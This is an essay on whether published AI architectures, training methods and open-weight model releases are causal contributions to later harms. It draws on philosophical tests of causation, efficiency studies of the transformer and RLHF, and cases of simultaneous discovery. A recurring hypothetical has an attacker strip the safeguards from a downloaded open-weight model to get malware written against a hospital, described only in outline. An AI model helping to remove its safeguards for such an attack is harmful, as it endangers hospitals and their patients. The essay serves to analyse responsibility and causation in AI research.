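# Foundational AI research, publications and released models as remote contributions to AI harm

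## What it takes for earlier work to be part of a later harm

Foundational AI research consists of the neural network designs, training methods, publicly downloadable models, and shared software and data that later AI systems build on. Much of it is public, and the people who publish it seldom know who will use it or for what. When a later system is involved in a harm, people may ask whether those who produced the work it was built on contributed to that harm. No AI catastrophe has happened, so any claim that earlier work contributed to one is conditional. But smaller harms have happened, and philosophers and lawyers have long argued over cases with a similar structure, such as house fires with two sources or elections in which no single vote decides the result.

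An *upstream developer* is whoever made the research, model, dataset or tool that others later build on. Four kinds of work matter here. An *architecture* is the plan of a neural network (which computations it performs, and in what order), and it saves later builders from inventing one. A *training method* is the procedure that turns such a plan into a working system by adjusting its internal numbers, so it gives later users a recipe for producing a capability. *Model weights* are those numbers after training, and whoever downloads them has the capability without paying for the training. A shared *tool or dataset*, such as a software library or a large collection of text, provides work already done or raw material. Someone who has the weights may have only an afternoon's work left, while someone who has only an architecture still has nearly everything left to do.

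### The but-for test and sufficient sets

Under the *but-for test*, the most familiar test of causation, an act caused an outcome if and only if the outcome would not have happened without the act. *Making a difference* means that the outcome would not have happened, or would have been different, without you.

The but-for test fails in some well-known cases. Richard Wright, an American legal scholar, described several in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985), and *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms* (Gunnemyr, 2021) works through them. In one, two people independently start fires, each large enough to destroy a house, and the fires merge and burn it down. If either fire had been absent, the other would still have destroyed the house, so by the but-for test neither fire caused the loss. This is *overdetermination*, in which more than one set of conditions is sufficient for the outcome, so no single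 contributor need make a difference. In another of Wright's cases, one man shoots a victim dead just as the victim is about to drink tea that someone else has poisoned. The victim would have died without the shot, so the shot fails the test, even though it plainly killed him and the poison had no effect. This is *preemption*, in which one cause brings about the outcome before a backup can.

*Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) offers one account of how something can be a cause when it is neither necessary nor sufficient for the outcome. Investigators conclude that a short-circuit caused a house fire. They know that it was not necessary, since an overturned oil stove could have done the same, and not sufficient, since nothing would have burned without flammable material nearby. Mackie argued that they mean the short-circuit belonged to a group of conditions that were together sufficient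 for the fire, and that the rest of the group would not have been sufficient without it. He called this an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. In symbols, C is an INUS condition of an outcome P when, for some X and Y, "(C and X) or Y" is necessary and sufficient for P, while neither C alone nor X alone is sufficient. X stands for the other conditions in C's group, and Y for every other way P could come about.

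A *sufficient set* is a group of actual conditions that together are enough to bring about an outcome. A member of a sufficient set is a *non-superfluous part* if the other members would not be enough without it.

Mackie also thought that when people say C caused P, they usually imply that no other set of conditions sufficient for P was present on that occasion. The two fires violate this requirement because each belongs to a different sufficient set. Wright's NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set") has no such requirement. In the 2013 wording that Gunnemyr quotes, a condition was a cause if and only if it was necessary for the sufficiency of some set of existing earlier conditions that was itself sufficient for the outcome. Each fire passes when combined with the wind, the oxygen and the dry timber. The reason, according to Yablo's *Relevance without Minimality*, is that the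 presence of other contributors, even ones sufficient by themselves, seems irrelevant to whether this one contributed.

Accounts also differ on whether the set of conditions can include members that aren't needed. Mackie's sufficient conditions are minimal, so every member is needed. Yablo formulates a looser version, on which a thing contributes if it is part of some actual circumstance that suffices for the outcome, and that circumstance would not suffice without it. This lets in too much, since Socrates' drinking hemlock in a toga passes the test although the toga contributed nothing to his death. Yablo considers requiring every part of the circumstance to be essential, but rejects this as too strict because extra help is still help. For example, the US Senate needs 51 members for a quorum. If 52 turn up together, the presence of all 52 seems wholly relevant to the quorum, even though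 any one of them could have stayed at home. His final account, "focused minimality", excludes only what is idle in the respects that matter to the outcome.

For AI, the looser version is mostly adequate, as long as it excludes anything the harm did not need. If a laboratory publishes weights together with a paper and a demonstration, and a later user needs only the weights, then publishing the weights contributed to the harm, but publishing the paper and demonstration did not. Surplus training data can still count as a contribution, because even when a dataset holds more documents than the training needed, a given document can belong to a smaller collection that is just large enough.

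### Two open models

Suppose a man wants to cripple a hospital's computers with malware that an AI model writes for him. He needs a capable model, a version of it without the safeguards that make it refuse such requests, and the intent to go through with the attack. Two laboratories have each released an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The two models, Model A and Model B, are equally capable, and their safeguards are equally easy to remove. He happens to see Model A first, downloads it, removes the safeguards and attacks the hospital. He never uses Model B.

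The stripped version is a *derivative model*, one made by modifying or further training a released model. Since it already contains Model A, it is cleaner to list his modification work as the condition than the stripped version itself. The sufficient set is then the release of Model A, his work on it, and his intent, with electricity, a working computer and a poorly defended hospital as background conditions. Without the release, he would have no model to modify or to use in the attack, so the release is a non-superfluous part of the attack.

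The release of Model A also made no difference to the outcome. If the laboratory had kept Model A private, he would have used Model B, and the hospital would still have lost its computers. The release can be a non-superfluous part and still fail the but-for test because the two tests use different comparisons. The first checks whether the other conditions in a particular set would be enough for the harm without the release, and Model B is not in that set. The but-for test checks whether the harm would have happened in a world without the release, and Model B would still have been available in that world.

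What about Model B, then? It is tempting to say that it passes too. Its release was an actual condition, and given that release, his skill and his intent, an attack was bound to follow. If "sufficient" means no more than that, Model B does pass, and Gunnemyr remarks that on a standard reading of sufficiency Wright's test goes wrong in just this way in some cases of preemption. Wright, he notes, has *causal* sufficiency in mind. A rough way to put the stronger requirement is that the steps by which a set produces its outcome must really have taken place. For Model B, somebody had to download it, modify it and run it, and nobody did. It stood where the poisoned tea stood, as a backup. (Had two strangers attacked the hospital at the same moment, one with each model, the case would be overdetermination and both releases would be parts of the harm.)

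Gunnemyr gives a harder case for Wright's NESS test. An engineer flips a railway switch, so that a late train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train arrives exactly as late as it would have anyway. Her flip passes the test because the flip, the approaching train and the right-hand track are together sufficient for the late arrival, while the train and the track without the flip are not. Yet it seems wrong to say that she contributed to the delay. A defender of open release could say the same of Model A, arguing that its release only changed how the attack came about.

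The two cases are only partly alike, because the engineer's flip only selected a route, whereas the attacker used Model A to write the malware. A closer match for the engineer would be someone who listed Model A above Model B on a download page. The NESS test counts that person as a cause too, which seems too broad. But the obvious alternative, the philosopher David Lewis's early account, has a similar fault. It traces causes along chains in which each step depends on the one before. If Model A's makers had not installed safeguards, the attacker would not have removed them, and if he had not removed them, his attack would have failed. Lewis's account therefore counts the safeguards as a cause of the attack. Using sufficient sets avoids this particular mistake, because the attack needed a model without safeguards and would have worked just as well if there had never been any.

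Many things belong to a sufficient set, including the power station that supplied the attacker's electricity. On Gunnemyr's account, so does everyone who fails to water a neighbour's dying plant, including the Queen of England. Mackie addressed this problem by fixing a *causal field*, the background assumed in asking a causal question. "What causes influenza?" has one answer if the field is human beings in general and another if it is people already exposed to the virus. In the hospital case, someone who asks what made the attack possible, given modern computing, is already treating the power station as background. Whether a ten-year-old paper on network design is also background depends on what the person asking wants to explain. Membership in a sufficient set also doesn't show how much each member contributed. Beebee and Kaiserman (2020), in *Causal Contribution in War*, treat being a cause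 as all-or-nothing but allow that some causes contribute more than others.

### A test for harms that have not happened

All of this starts from a harm that has already occurred, and the set Wright examines contains only conditions that existed. For an AI catastrophe, there is no outcome to trace back from, and nobody can yet tell which of several similar models an attacker would pick. A laboratory deciding on a release needs a test it can apply when it makes that decision.

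The philosopher Julia Nefsky proposed such a condition in *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017). She was addressing problems like climate change, where many people together bring about an outcome but no single person seems to alter it. Summarizing the project in *Featured Philosop-her*, Nefsky (2016) claims that an act can help without making a difference, though not just any causal contribution helps. Fanciullo, in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, states the condition in full before objecting that it recommends pointless acts. Under this condition, an act that could be part of what causes an outcome is non-superfluous, and so could help to bring the outcome about, if and only if, at the time of acting, it is possible that the outcome will fail to come about at least partly because of a lack of such acts.

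Her example of an act that fails is a driver adding money to a parking meter. Someone has already paid until six o'clock, and parking is free after six, but the driver adds more money anyway. The police see a time later than six on the meter and don't ticket the car. The extra money was part of what caused the driver to escape a ticket, but it was superfluous, because a shortage of money in the meter could never have led to one.

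In the hospital case, let the outcome be the attack and the relevant acts be releases of capable open-weight models. Suppose first that neither model is out yet. The attack may never happen, partly because no such model is released, so releasing either model meets Nefsky's condition. Only one of the releases will turn out to have helped. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, points out that an act that meets the condition *could* help, but that it did not help if it never becomes part of the cause. Model B's release never becomes part of the cause of the attack, so it did not help.

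Suppose instead that Model B came out a year earlier, that copies of it cannot be recalled, and that the attacker is certain to find one. His attack can no longer fail for lack of a capable open model, so releasing Model A now does not meet Nefsky's condition, even if he goes on to choose it. If he does, Model A will still be a non-superfluous part of the set that actually did the harm, just as the extra money was part of why the driver got no ticket. Both can be true because being a non-superfluous part depends on a place in a set that has already produced its outcome, while Nefsky's condition concerns what is still undecided when someone acts.

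Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, distinguishes open cases from closed ones. In one open case, ten thousand people can each pour a pint of water into a cart bound for thirsty men in the desert, and how much relief the men get depends on how many people do. The case is closed if a perfectly reliable machine will top up the cart whatever anyone does. Even when a harm is coming anyway, a person may have reason not to be among its causes. Nefsky cites Bernard Williams's story of George, a chemist who could take a job in weapons research and knows that someone else will take it if he refuses, but she treats this as a separate problem from the one her condition addresses. Many AI researchers will recognise George's position, though they can rarely be as sure that someone else would do the work if they refused.

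The condition requires only a possibility, which may be remote. *Individual contributions to collective harm* (2019) examines the view of Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland, which takes probability into account. They imagine fifty-one people each shovelling a load of garden waste into a lake, where forty loads raise the water enough to drown a man on an island. If the loads go in one after another, the first forty drown him and the other eleven contribute nothing. On their view, the reason against shovelling is the chance that one's load will be among those that do the harm, and this reason gets stronger as the chance and the harm grow. The same reasoning applies easily to a laboratory that cannot know whether an attacker will choose its model. The paper raises the objection that when the chance is small, the benefits of the act may outweigh it too easily. This is a serious worry for AI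 releases because their benefits can be large.

### Three separate questions

To show that earlier work was part of a harm is not yet to show that anyone should answer for it. Wright (2001), in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, complains that American tort law runs such matters together. Whether the defendant's conduct was wrongful comes first, whether it contributed to the injury is a matter of fact, and how far legal responsibility should reach is a further judgement of value. The phrase "legal cause" blurs the last two. Wright finds it no clearer than the older phrase "proximate cause", which wrongly suggests that a cause must lie close to the harm in time or space. (Almost a quarter of the people in one study took it to mean an "approximate cause" or something equally mistaken.)

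For AI, the corresponding questions are whether the work contributed to the harm, whether its author is responsible, meaning that they owe someone an answer or a remedy, and whether releasing it was wrong given what the author could know at the time. The answer to one question does not settle the others. Beebee and Kaiserman imagine a man who carelessly drops a lit cigarette and starts a forest fire. Others put it out, and later a lightning strike starts a new fire that threatens someone's life. The man behaved badly but did not contribute to the danger the victim now faces.

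The philosopher Christopher Kutz thinks people can also be responsible without having done wrong. In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky retells his story of two friends at a picnic. One spreads the blanket over a flower bed while the other is fetching the drinks. The second friend has done nothing wrong, but Kutz thinks he still owes the gardener some response because it was his picnic too. Nefsky accepts that the second friend may be accountable but doubts that this shows he ought to have acted otherwise.

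Whether a release was part of a harm is a separate question from whether the release was wrong. Suppose that the two laboratories released their models on the same day, with the same safeguards and the same knowledge of what could go wrong. Only Model A was part of the attack on the hospital, because a stranger later chose to download it instead of Model B. Since the laboratories behaved identically, if releasing Model A was wrong, releasing Model B was wrong as well.

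## Published architectures and training methods as parts of later AI systems

In the hospital example, the attacker needed Model A, and Model A's makers needed methods they had not invented. An earlier paper is a non-superfluous part of Model A only if the model uses something in the paper and everything else that went into the model (the chips, the text, the engineers' other knowledge) would not have been enough to give it the ability that the harm depends on. A method that only made training cheaper can therefore count, if the makers could not otherwise have afforded to train a model with that ability. The makers must also have got the method from the paper, either by reading it or through colleagues, code or courses that drew on it.

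### The idea, the paper and the act of publishing

A method, the paper that describes it and the publication of that paper are separate things, and a later AI system can depend on one without depending on the others. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's leading language models, in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) while working at Google. Google's own engineers could have used the design even if the paper had stayed inside the company, so a Google system depends on the design but may not depend on the publication. A system at another company whose engineers learned the design from the paper depends on the design, the paper and its publication. If that company had worked out the design independently, its system would depend only on the design. Some methods are never published, since companies may keep their algorithmic innovations secret,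 as *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out.

A later system can also depend on a paper when one of the paper's main ideas turns out to be wrong. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as the model grows, and they advised developers to use most of any extra computing power to make models larger. Developers followed this advice for about two years, until Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that it was wrong. A system built today does not use the 2020 advice, but it may well depend on the 2020 paper, because the corrected advice started from the same kind of curve.

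### What four of the methods do

Before the transformer, the standard language models were recurrent networks, mainly a type called the LSTM (long short-term memory). A recurrent network works through a text one token, or word fragment, at a time. Each step needs the result of the step before, so a chip that could do thousands of calculations at once spends much of its time waiting. Vaswani and colleagues replaced recurrence with *attention*. For each token the network computes three lists of numbers, a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it compares that token's query with every token's key, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

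Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values for the whole text, and softmax converts scores into weights. Dividing by the square root of d, the length of a key, stops the scores from growing so large that learning stalls. In training, the chip can process every token at once, and any two tokens are one step apart however much text lies between them. The larger of the 2017 models trained for three and a half days on eight chips and beat the best earlier systems at English–German translation. Without the transformer or a good substitute, a current system would need far more computation to reach the same performance.

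*Compute-optimal scaling* is a rule for dividing a training budget. The computation C needed to train a model is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. With C fixed, a bigger model means less text. Kaplan's group had advised that with ten times the budget, a developer should make the model 5.5 times bigger and use 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and fitted their prediction error L to

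L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is the error that no model can remove, and the other two terms are the error from having too few parameters and too little text. Minimizing L for a fixed budget, they found that size and text should grow about equally, so that ten times the budget means a little over three times as much of each. To test this they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on the budget that had produced Gopher, which had 280 billion, but with more than four times the text. Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tasks.

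A developer unaware of this result could still build a capable model, but would pay several times more for it or settle for a worse one. Not all current developers follow the recommended ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), many deliberately train small models on far more text, because small models are cheaper to run.

After this kind of training, a model continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains it to answer. People rate or compare the model's responses, a second network learns to predict their ratings, and further training shifts the model towards responses the second network scores highly. Developers use the same procedure to make models refuse dangerous requests, although Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) observe in *International AI Safety Report*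 that human ratings can be inconsistent, incomplete or systematically wrong. Without this tuning, a model would know much the same things but would be harder to direct. When OpenAI released InstructGPT, an early model trained this way, *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* pointed out that a version with 1.3 billion parameters performed as well as an older model with 175 billion, and predicted that people interested only in capability would want the method too.

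In *reinforcement learning on checkable answers*, a program replaces the human raters. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a coding task many times, the program checks the answer or runs the code, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Developers can do this on an enormous scale because no person has to grade the attempts, and models trained this way learn to work through long chains of intermediate steps. Without it, a current system would probably be much weaker at long problems in mathematics and programming. It is less clear that developers needed this particular method. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* mentions claims that other techniques produce equally good reasoning, and Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, calls the success of reinforcement learning substantially a breakthrough in data.

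### How much progress rests on a few methods

Researchers usually measure the value of architectures and training methods by the computation they save. A method that achieves the same performance with half the computation is worth a factor of two. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analyzed 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computation needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. Over nine years, that rate would reduce the computation needed by a factor of about 22,000. They estimated that the transformer contributed a factor of about 7, with a range from 3 to 46, but warned that their approach could not reliably measure the effect of individual innovations and that experiments would measure it better.

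In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran *ablations*, among other experiments. In an ablation, researchers remove or replace one component of a system at a time and measure how much more computation the system then needs. Most of the components they tested improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. The separate gains over an LSTM multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times more efficient than an LSTM.

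That left most of the 22,000 unexplained, so the team trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8 times at an easy performance target to 29 times at a harder one. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, they estimated that moving from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, correcting Kaplan's advice contributed a factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted contributed a factor of 2.6. These factors multiply to about 3,360. Measured on a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplied factors into shares that add up, the first two changes account for 88 percent of the total.

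I would not put much weight on the exact figures. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, in which Ho returns to the 2024 estimate, objects that the paper extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude of compute. An earlier version of the study gave a total of 6,930, the figure that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses. The finding that a few changes dominate looks more reliable, since it held when the team varied the gap between the LSTM and transformer curves by 25 percent in either direction. But they ran no experiments on training data, and Ho now thinks that better data may account for most of the gains credited to algorithms.

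A successor study, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), compared 809 more recent models, released between late 2022 and early 2025. Among the best models, the amount of computation explained 80 to 90 percent of performance. Methods shared across the industry made training 7.5 times more efficient over the period, and some companies' own techniques made much larger differences among small models.

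Nearly all of these models are transformers, and a feature they all share cannot explain why one does better than another, even if none of them could work without it. This finding therefore doesn't show that published architectures hardly matter any more. The benefits of extra computation may themselves depend on the architecture. Ho's group noted that their figure for the transformer could be too low if the design also made it easier to use more computation.

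### What these measurements leave open

An ablation is close to a direct test for a non-superfluous part, because it removes one method and checks how well the rest work without it. But it measures prediction error in a small experimental model, while a harm depends on what a large system can do. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some components barely change efficiency but make training more stable, so a component with a score near one could still be what keeps an expensive training run from failing.

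Estimates from trends are less direct evidence on this question. Developers adopted new methods in the same years that they bought more chips, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a hypothetical example in which everyone switches from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then only trains bigger transformers until 2025. The trend method would show algorithmic progress every year, even though nobody invented anything after the first year, because the benefit of the switch grows with scale.

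Neither kind of study shows what people would have done without the method. The LSTM is a weak stand-in for what they would have used instead, because researchers have put so little work into scaling it up, and Gundlach's team accept that better settings might narrow the gap. The figures also don't measure the effect of publishing a method. The factor of 352 is an estimate of what developers gain by using transformers, but how much they gained from the publication of *Attention Is All You Need* depends on how soon they would have got the design some other way.

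### Whether another architecture could have served

One objection is that another architecture would have done the same job if nobody had invented the transformer. By 2017, two rival translation systems, ByteNet and ConvS2S, could also process a text in parallel, using convolutions (operations that combine neighbouring positions). ConvS2S did clearly worse than the smaller transformer in the comparison that Vaswani and colleagues published, but it was still a plausible alternative. It scored 25.2 on the standard translation measure, against 27.3 for the transformer, and used three times the computation.

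More recent work gives the objection some support. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports other changes to network design whose benefits, like the transformer's, increase with scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have developed methods that work well at large scale because computing budgets were rising. Without the transformer, they would presumably have used the same budgets to look for something else that scales.

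Even the LSTM might eventually have reached today's capabilities. The compute used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year, and at that rate a 352-fold gap would take a little over four years to close (somewhat longer in practice, since the gap widens with scale). This is a rough estimate based on an uncertain figure, and it assumes that investors would have kept paying for much worse results. Still, my guess is that the transformer affected when today's capabilities arrived much more than whether they would ever arrive.

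The transformer is a non-superfluous part of the AI systems that use it, even if the objector is right that an equally good architecture would have appeared in the same year. In that case, the transformer made no difference to what AI systems can now do or to any harm they cause. But the engineers who built these systems wrote code for attention and chose settings to suit it, and the systems do not work without it. The different code they would have written for another architecture belongs to a different sufficient set, which nobody assembled. Unlike Model B, which the attacker could have downloaded, the imagined architecture never existed.

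### Methods that later systems dropped

If using sufficient sets let in every publication in the history of the field, it would not be worth much. It does not even let in everything in *Attention Is All You Need*. Attention by itself takes no account of word order, so the 2017 design added a pattern of sine and cosine values to each token to mark its position. Later developers replaced this with a different scheme, called rotary encoding. For a system that uses rotary encoding, attention is a part and the sine pattern is not. (The pattern did help to produce the 2017 results, which persuaded other people to try attention, so it has a place in the history of the later system. That is a much thinner connection than being one of the things the system runs on.)

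The clearest exclusions are small improvements that nobody adopted. Since RLHF was introduced, researchers have proposed many variants of the formulas that developers use to train a model on preferences. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared 20 variants of one popular method as part of about 240 training runs. The choice of variant changed results by about 1 percentage point, while the size of the model changed them by about 50. The models were fairly small and came from a single family, so these numbers may not hold for the largest systems. A variant that no later developer used or built on is not part of any later system, and its authors did not contribute to what those systems do, however many people cited the paper.

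A small effect is not enough to exclude a method, though. Gundlach found in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that most of the gains in contests to train a small model to a fixed standard as fast as possible seemed to come from modest design changes rather than new kinds of network. If a system needed several such changes to become capable enough for some harm, each can be a part of that system, even if any one of them could have been left out.

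### Safety research that also raises capability

RLHF is the best-known method that people developed partly for safety and that also made AI products more useful. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defends working on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. Christiano argues that the simplest plausible ways of getting AI systems to do what people want involve training them on human judgements of their behaviour, and that researchers had to get a basic version working before they could study how it fails or build anything better. Christiano also addresses the concern that this work sped up AI, arguing that other techniques worked nearly as well and that companies would have developed RLHF anyway. Christiano's self-described wild guess was that this work and early language-model training at OpenAI had together brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

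Readers disputed this at length in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. One argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had prompted about $10 billion of additional investment in AI. Christiano replied that the free chat interface and improvements to the underlying model mattered more, and that training on good example dialogues would have had a similar effect to RLHF.

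The best evidence in the exchange concerns two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Only the second used reinforcement learning, and Christiano had seen comparisons in which it was modestly better. But another commenter pointed out that the first had also learned from responses that human reviewers rated highly. The comparison is therefore evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show how much human feedback contributed overall. The two models may also have had different training data. On the other side, a critic cited Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot as an example of the result of skipping RLHF, but this relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

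By the end, Christiano and his critic disagreed less than it had first seemed. Christiano was willing to accept that ChatGPT had raised total AI investment by 2 to 5 percent, and estimated that its release had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. The critic thought the new money would speed up AI development more than ordinary investment would.

Another reader argued that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, safety researchers achieved nothing by developing it, and if not, they did harm by advancing capability. Christiano answered that doing something sooner or differently matters even if it was going to happen anyway, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. I think this is right, but it weakens the earlier defence, because if getting RLHF sooner had some value for safety, it also made some difference to capability.

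Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a direct reply from an AI company, presses this point. It argues that something obvious to one researcher may not be obvious to others, and that if every safety researcher excused small accelerations in this way, they would add up. Both points seem fair. It is less convincing when it argues that a small early advance has large effects later because progress is exponential. A week's head start on an exponential curve is still a week's head start at the end. The dangerous system arrives much earlier only if the head start also speeds up later progress, for example by attracting investment, which is why the argument about ChatGPT and the $10 billion matters so much.

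If companies would have developed RLHF anyway, the research may have made little difference, but RLHF is still part of the systems that use it. If Model A's makers used RLHF, the attacker had to remove the refusals it had taught the model, but he kept the tendency to follow instructions, which he needed to get his malware written. RLHF was then part of the attack, even though its developers wanted safer models. If the makers used only example dialogues instead, RLHF was not part of the attack unless it had shaped those dialogues or the model in some other way.

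## How rediscovery and the spread of knowledge affect contribution

Christiano defended RLHF partly by arguing that companies would have developed it anyway. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make today's AI systems possible, expressed the same idea after leaving Google in 2023. He told *The New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work and that he consoled himself with what he called the normal excuse: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

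### The argument, premise by premise

As a reply to someone who blames a researcher for a later harm, the excuse needs four premises:

1. If this researcher had not published the method, someone else would have.
2. The other publication would have led to the same harm at about the same time.
3. A publication that makes no difference to a harm is not part of it.
4. Nobody is answerable for a harm that their work was not part of.

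Whether a publication made a difference depends on whether a rival would have published and whether the same harm would have followed. Answering this takes evidence about rivals, and the answer varies from one method to another. But a publication can be part of a harm without making a difference, as the two house fires show. So even if Hinton were right about all his rivals, his papers would still be part of any harm that depended on their contents, and the premise about who is answerable would not apply.

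A defender can concede this and say that unneeded contributions carry no moral weight. *Valuing Unnecessary Causal Contributions* (2015) supports that view with a story about a demon who holds a referendum on blowing up the world. The demon will spare the world if at least 50 people vote against destroying it, but will torture one puppy for each person who does. Suppose a voter knows that 50 such votes are already in. Another vote would also be a cause of the world's survival, but it would get a puppy tortured for nothing. The vote would not be worth casting even if the voter only had to give up a lollipop. Saving the world matters vastly more than a lollipop, so the post concludes that an unneeded contribution to saving it is worth almost nothing.

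The story depends on the x-ray vision. With 50 votes in and a trustworthy demon, the outcome can't fail to happen for lack of votes, so the extra vote fails Nefsky's condition too. The story is a good model for a researcher who knows that a method is already public. But Hinton's excuse is about what rivals would have done later, which a researcher deciding whether to publish can usually only guess.

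Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024), in *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*, offer a way to handle the guess. They contrast two measures of how much an act helps. A *dependence* measure tracks the act's chance of making a difference, while a *production* measure tracks its part in bringing about the outcome, whether or not the outcome depended on it. They read Nefsky as using a restricted production measure and argue for a dependence measure instead, because people need to compare their reasons for joining different efforts. On their view, other things being equal, the strength of a reason to contribute is proportional to the contribution's expected benefits, including avoided harms.

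If a researcher is 90 percent sure that a rival will publish an equally harmful paper just as soon, they have about a tenth as much reason to hold back as a researcher without rivals. The rival's paper would also bring the method's benefits, so the reason to publish shrinks by the same proportion. Being replaceable therefore makes the decision matter less without shifting the balance towards publishing.

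### How often discoveries come twice

The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922). They thought that an invention becomes likely once its ingredients are in circulation, whoever combines them. Robert Merton, who had studied 264 such cases with Elinor Barber, went further and argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that many discoveries look unique only because other scientists who were working towards them stopped when they saw the result in print.

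Neither list shows what share of discoveries were made more than once. Ogburn and Thomas did not count the discoveries that nobody repeated, and their total depends on how alike two results must be to count as the same one. Merton's point about abandoned work is a good reason to think that such lists are too short, but it also makes the thesis hard to refute, since any discovery without a known rival may have had a hidden one. Repeats can also come decades later. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and three botanists reported similar results only in 1900.

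A much closer pair appeared in October 2026. The problem, called 3-SAT, starts from a list of clauses, each joining three variables or their negations with "or". The task is to decide whether some setting of the variables to true or false makes every clause true. With n variables, trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which holds that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

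On October 26 OpenAI published a 3-SAT algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the exponent as roughly n × log log n / √(log n). Anthropic posted its own refutation by the next day. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model discovered the algorithm and had found its core on October 16, ten days before OpenAI published. The two algorithms are different. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, analyzed both and placed OpenAI's outside the class that contains Anthropic's.

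This case supports the claim that "someone else would have published it" about as well as a single case can. If OpenAI had not published its result, the hypothesis would probably still have been settled within days. But the case is a poorer guide to AI research in general. Both laboratories had strong models trained on much the same literature, and a computer can check a proof as soon as somebody has written it out in full. A new training method may need months of experiments on expensive hardware before anyone knows whether it works, so fewer groups can find it and the gaps between their discoveries are probably longer.

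### Knowing that it can be done

Most of the work that followed the two refutations depended on them. By October 28, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof. These proofs are not evidence that outsiders were about to refute the hypothesis on their own, because both started from a problem that somebody had already solved.

News of a result helps other researchers even without the published details. Before October, anyone looking for a fast 3-SAT algorithm had to assume that a hypothesis underlying much of their colleagues' work was false. After the announcement, they knew that such an algorithm existed. In *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher whose open problem was solved by an AI system says that the proof was very hard to read, but that it helped to know which way the problem would resolve.

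News also changes what people work on. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, which can make its difficulty self-fulfilling. A solution ends that reputation and may draw attention to neighbouring problems. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that within days of an AI proof about one of Paul Erdős's problems, related techniques had solved other important problems, and that within weeks human mathematicians had substantially improved the original result.

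An announcement therefore reveals part of a discovery even when the method stays secret, as with the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026. This makes it harder to tell whether rivals would have made the discovery independently. Just after OpenAI disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, Anthropic employees said that their model, Claude Mythos, could solve the problem too, according to Developments Today's *Another claimed AI math breakthrough arrives fast*. That resembles the October pair, but it is weaker evidence of independent discovery because Anthropic's staff already knew the conjecture was false. When rivals match a result soon after its publication, the publication can look unnecessary even if it encouraged them to try.

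### What a year's head start changes

Hinton's excuse, that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't, leaves out when they would have done it. A harm that comes a year earlier is a different outcome, because it happens at a different time and often to different people.

Suppose a published method lets criminals shut down two hospitals a year, and a rival would have published it one year later. The earlier paper then adds two shutdowns. More generally, if a method causes a steady r harms a year once it is public, and a paper makes it public t years earlier, the paper adds about r × t harms. For OpenAI's algorithm, t may have been a single day, which would make the added harm tiny even if the algorithm had been dangerous.

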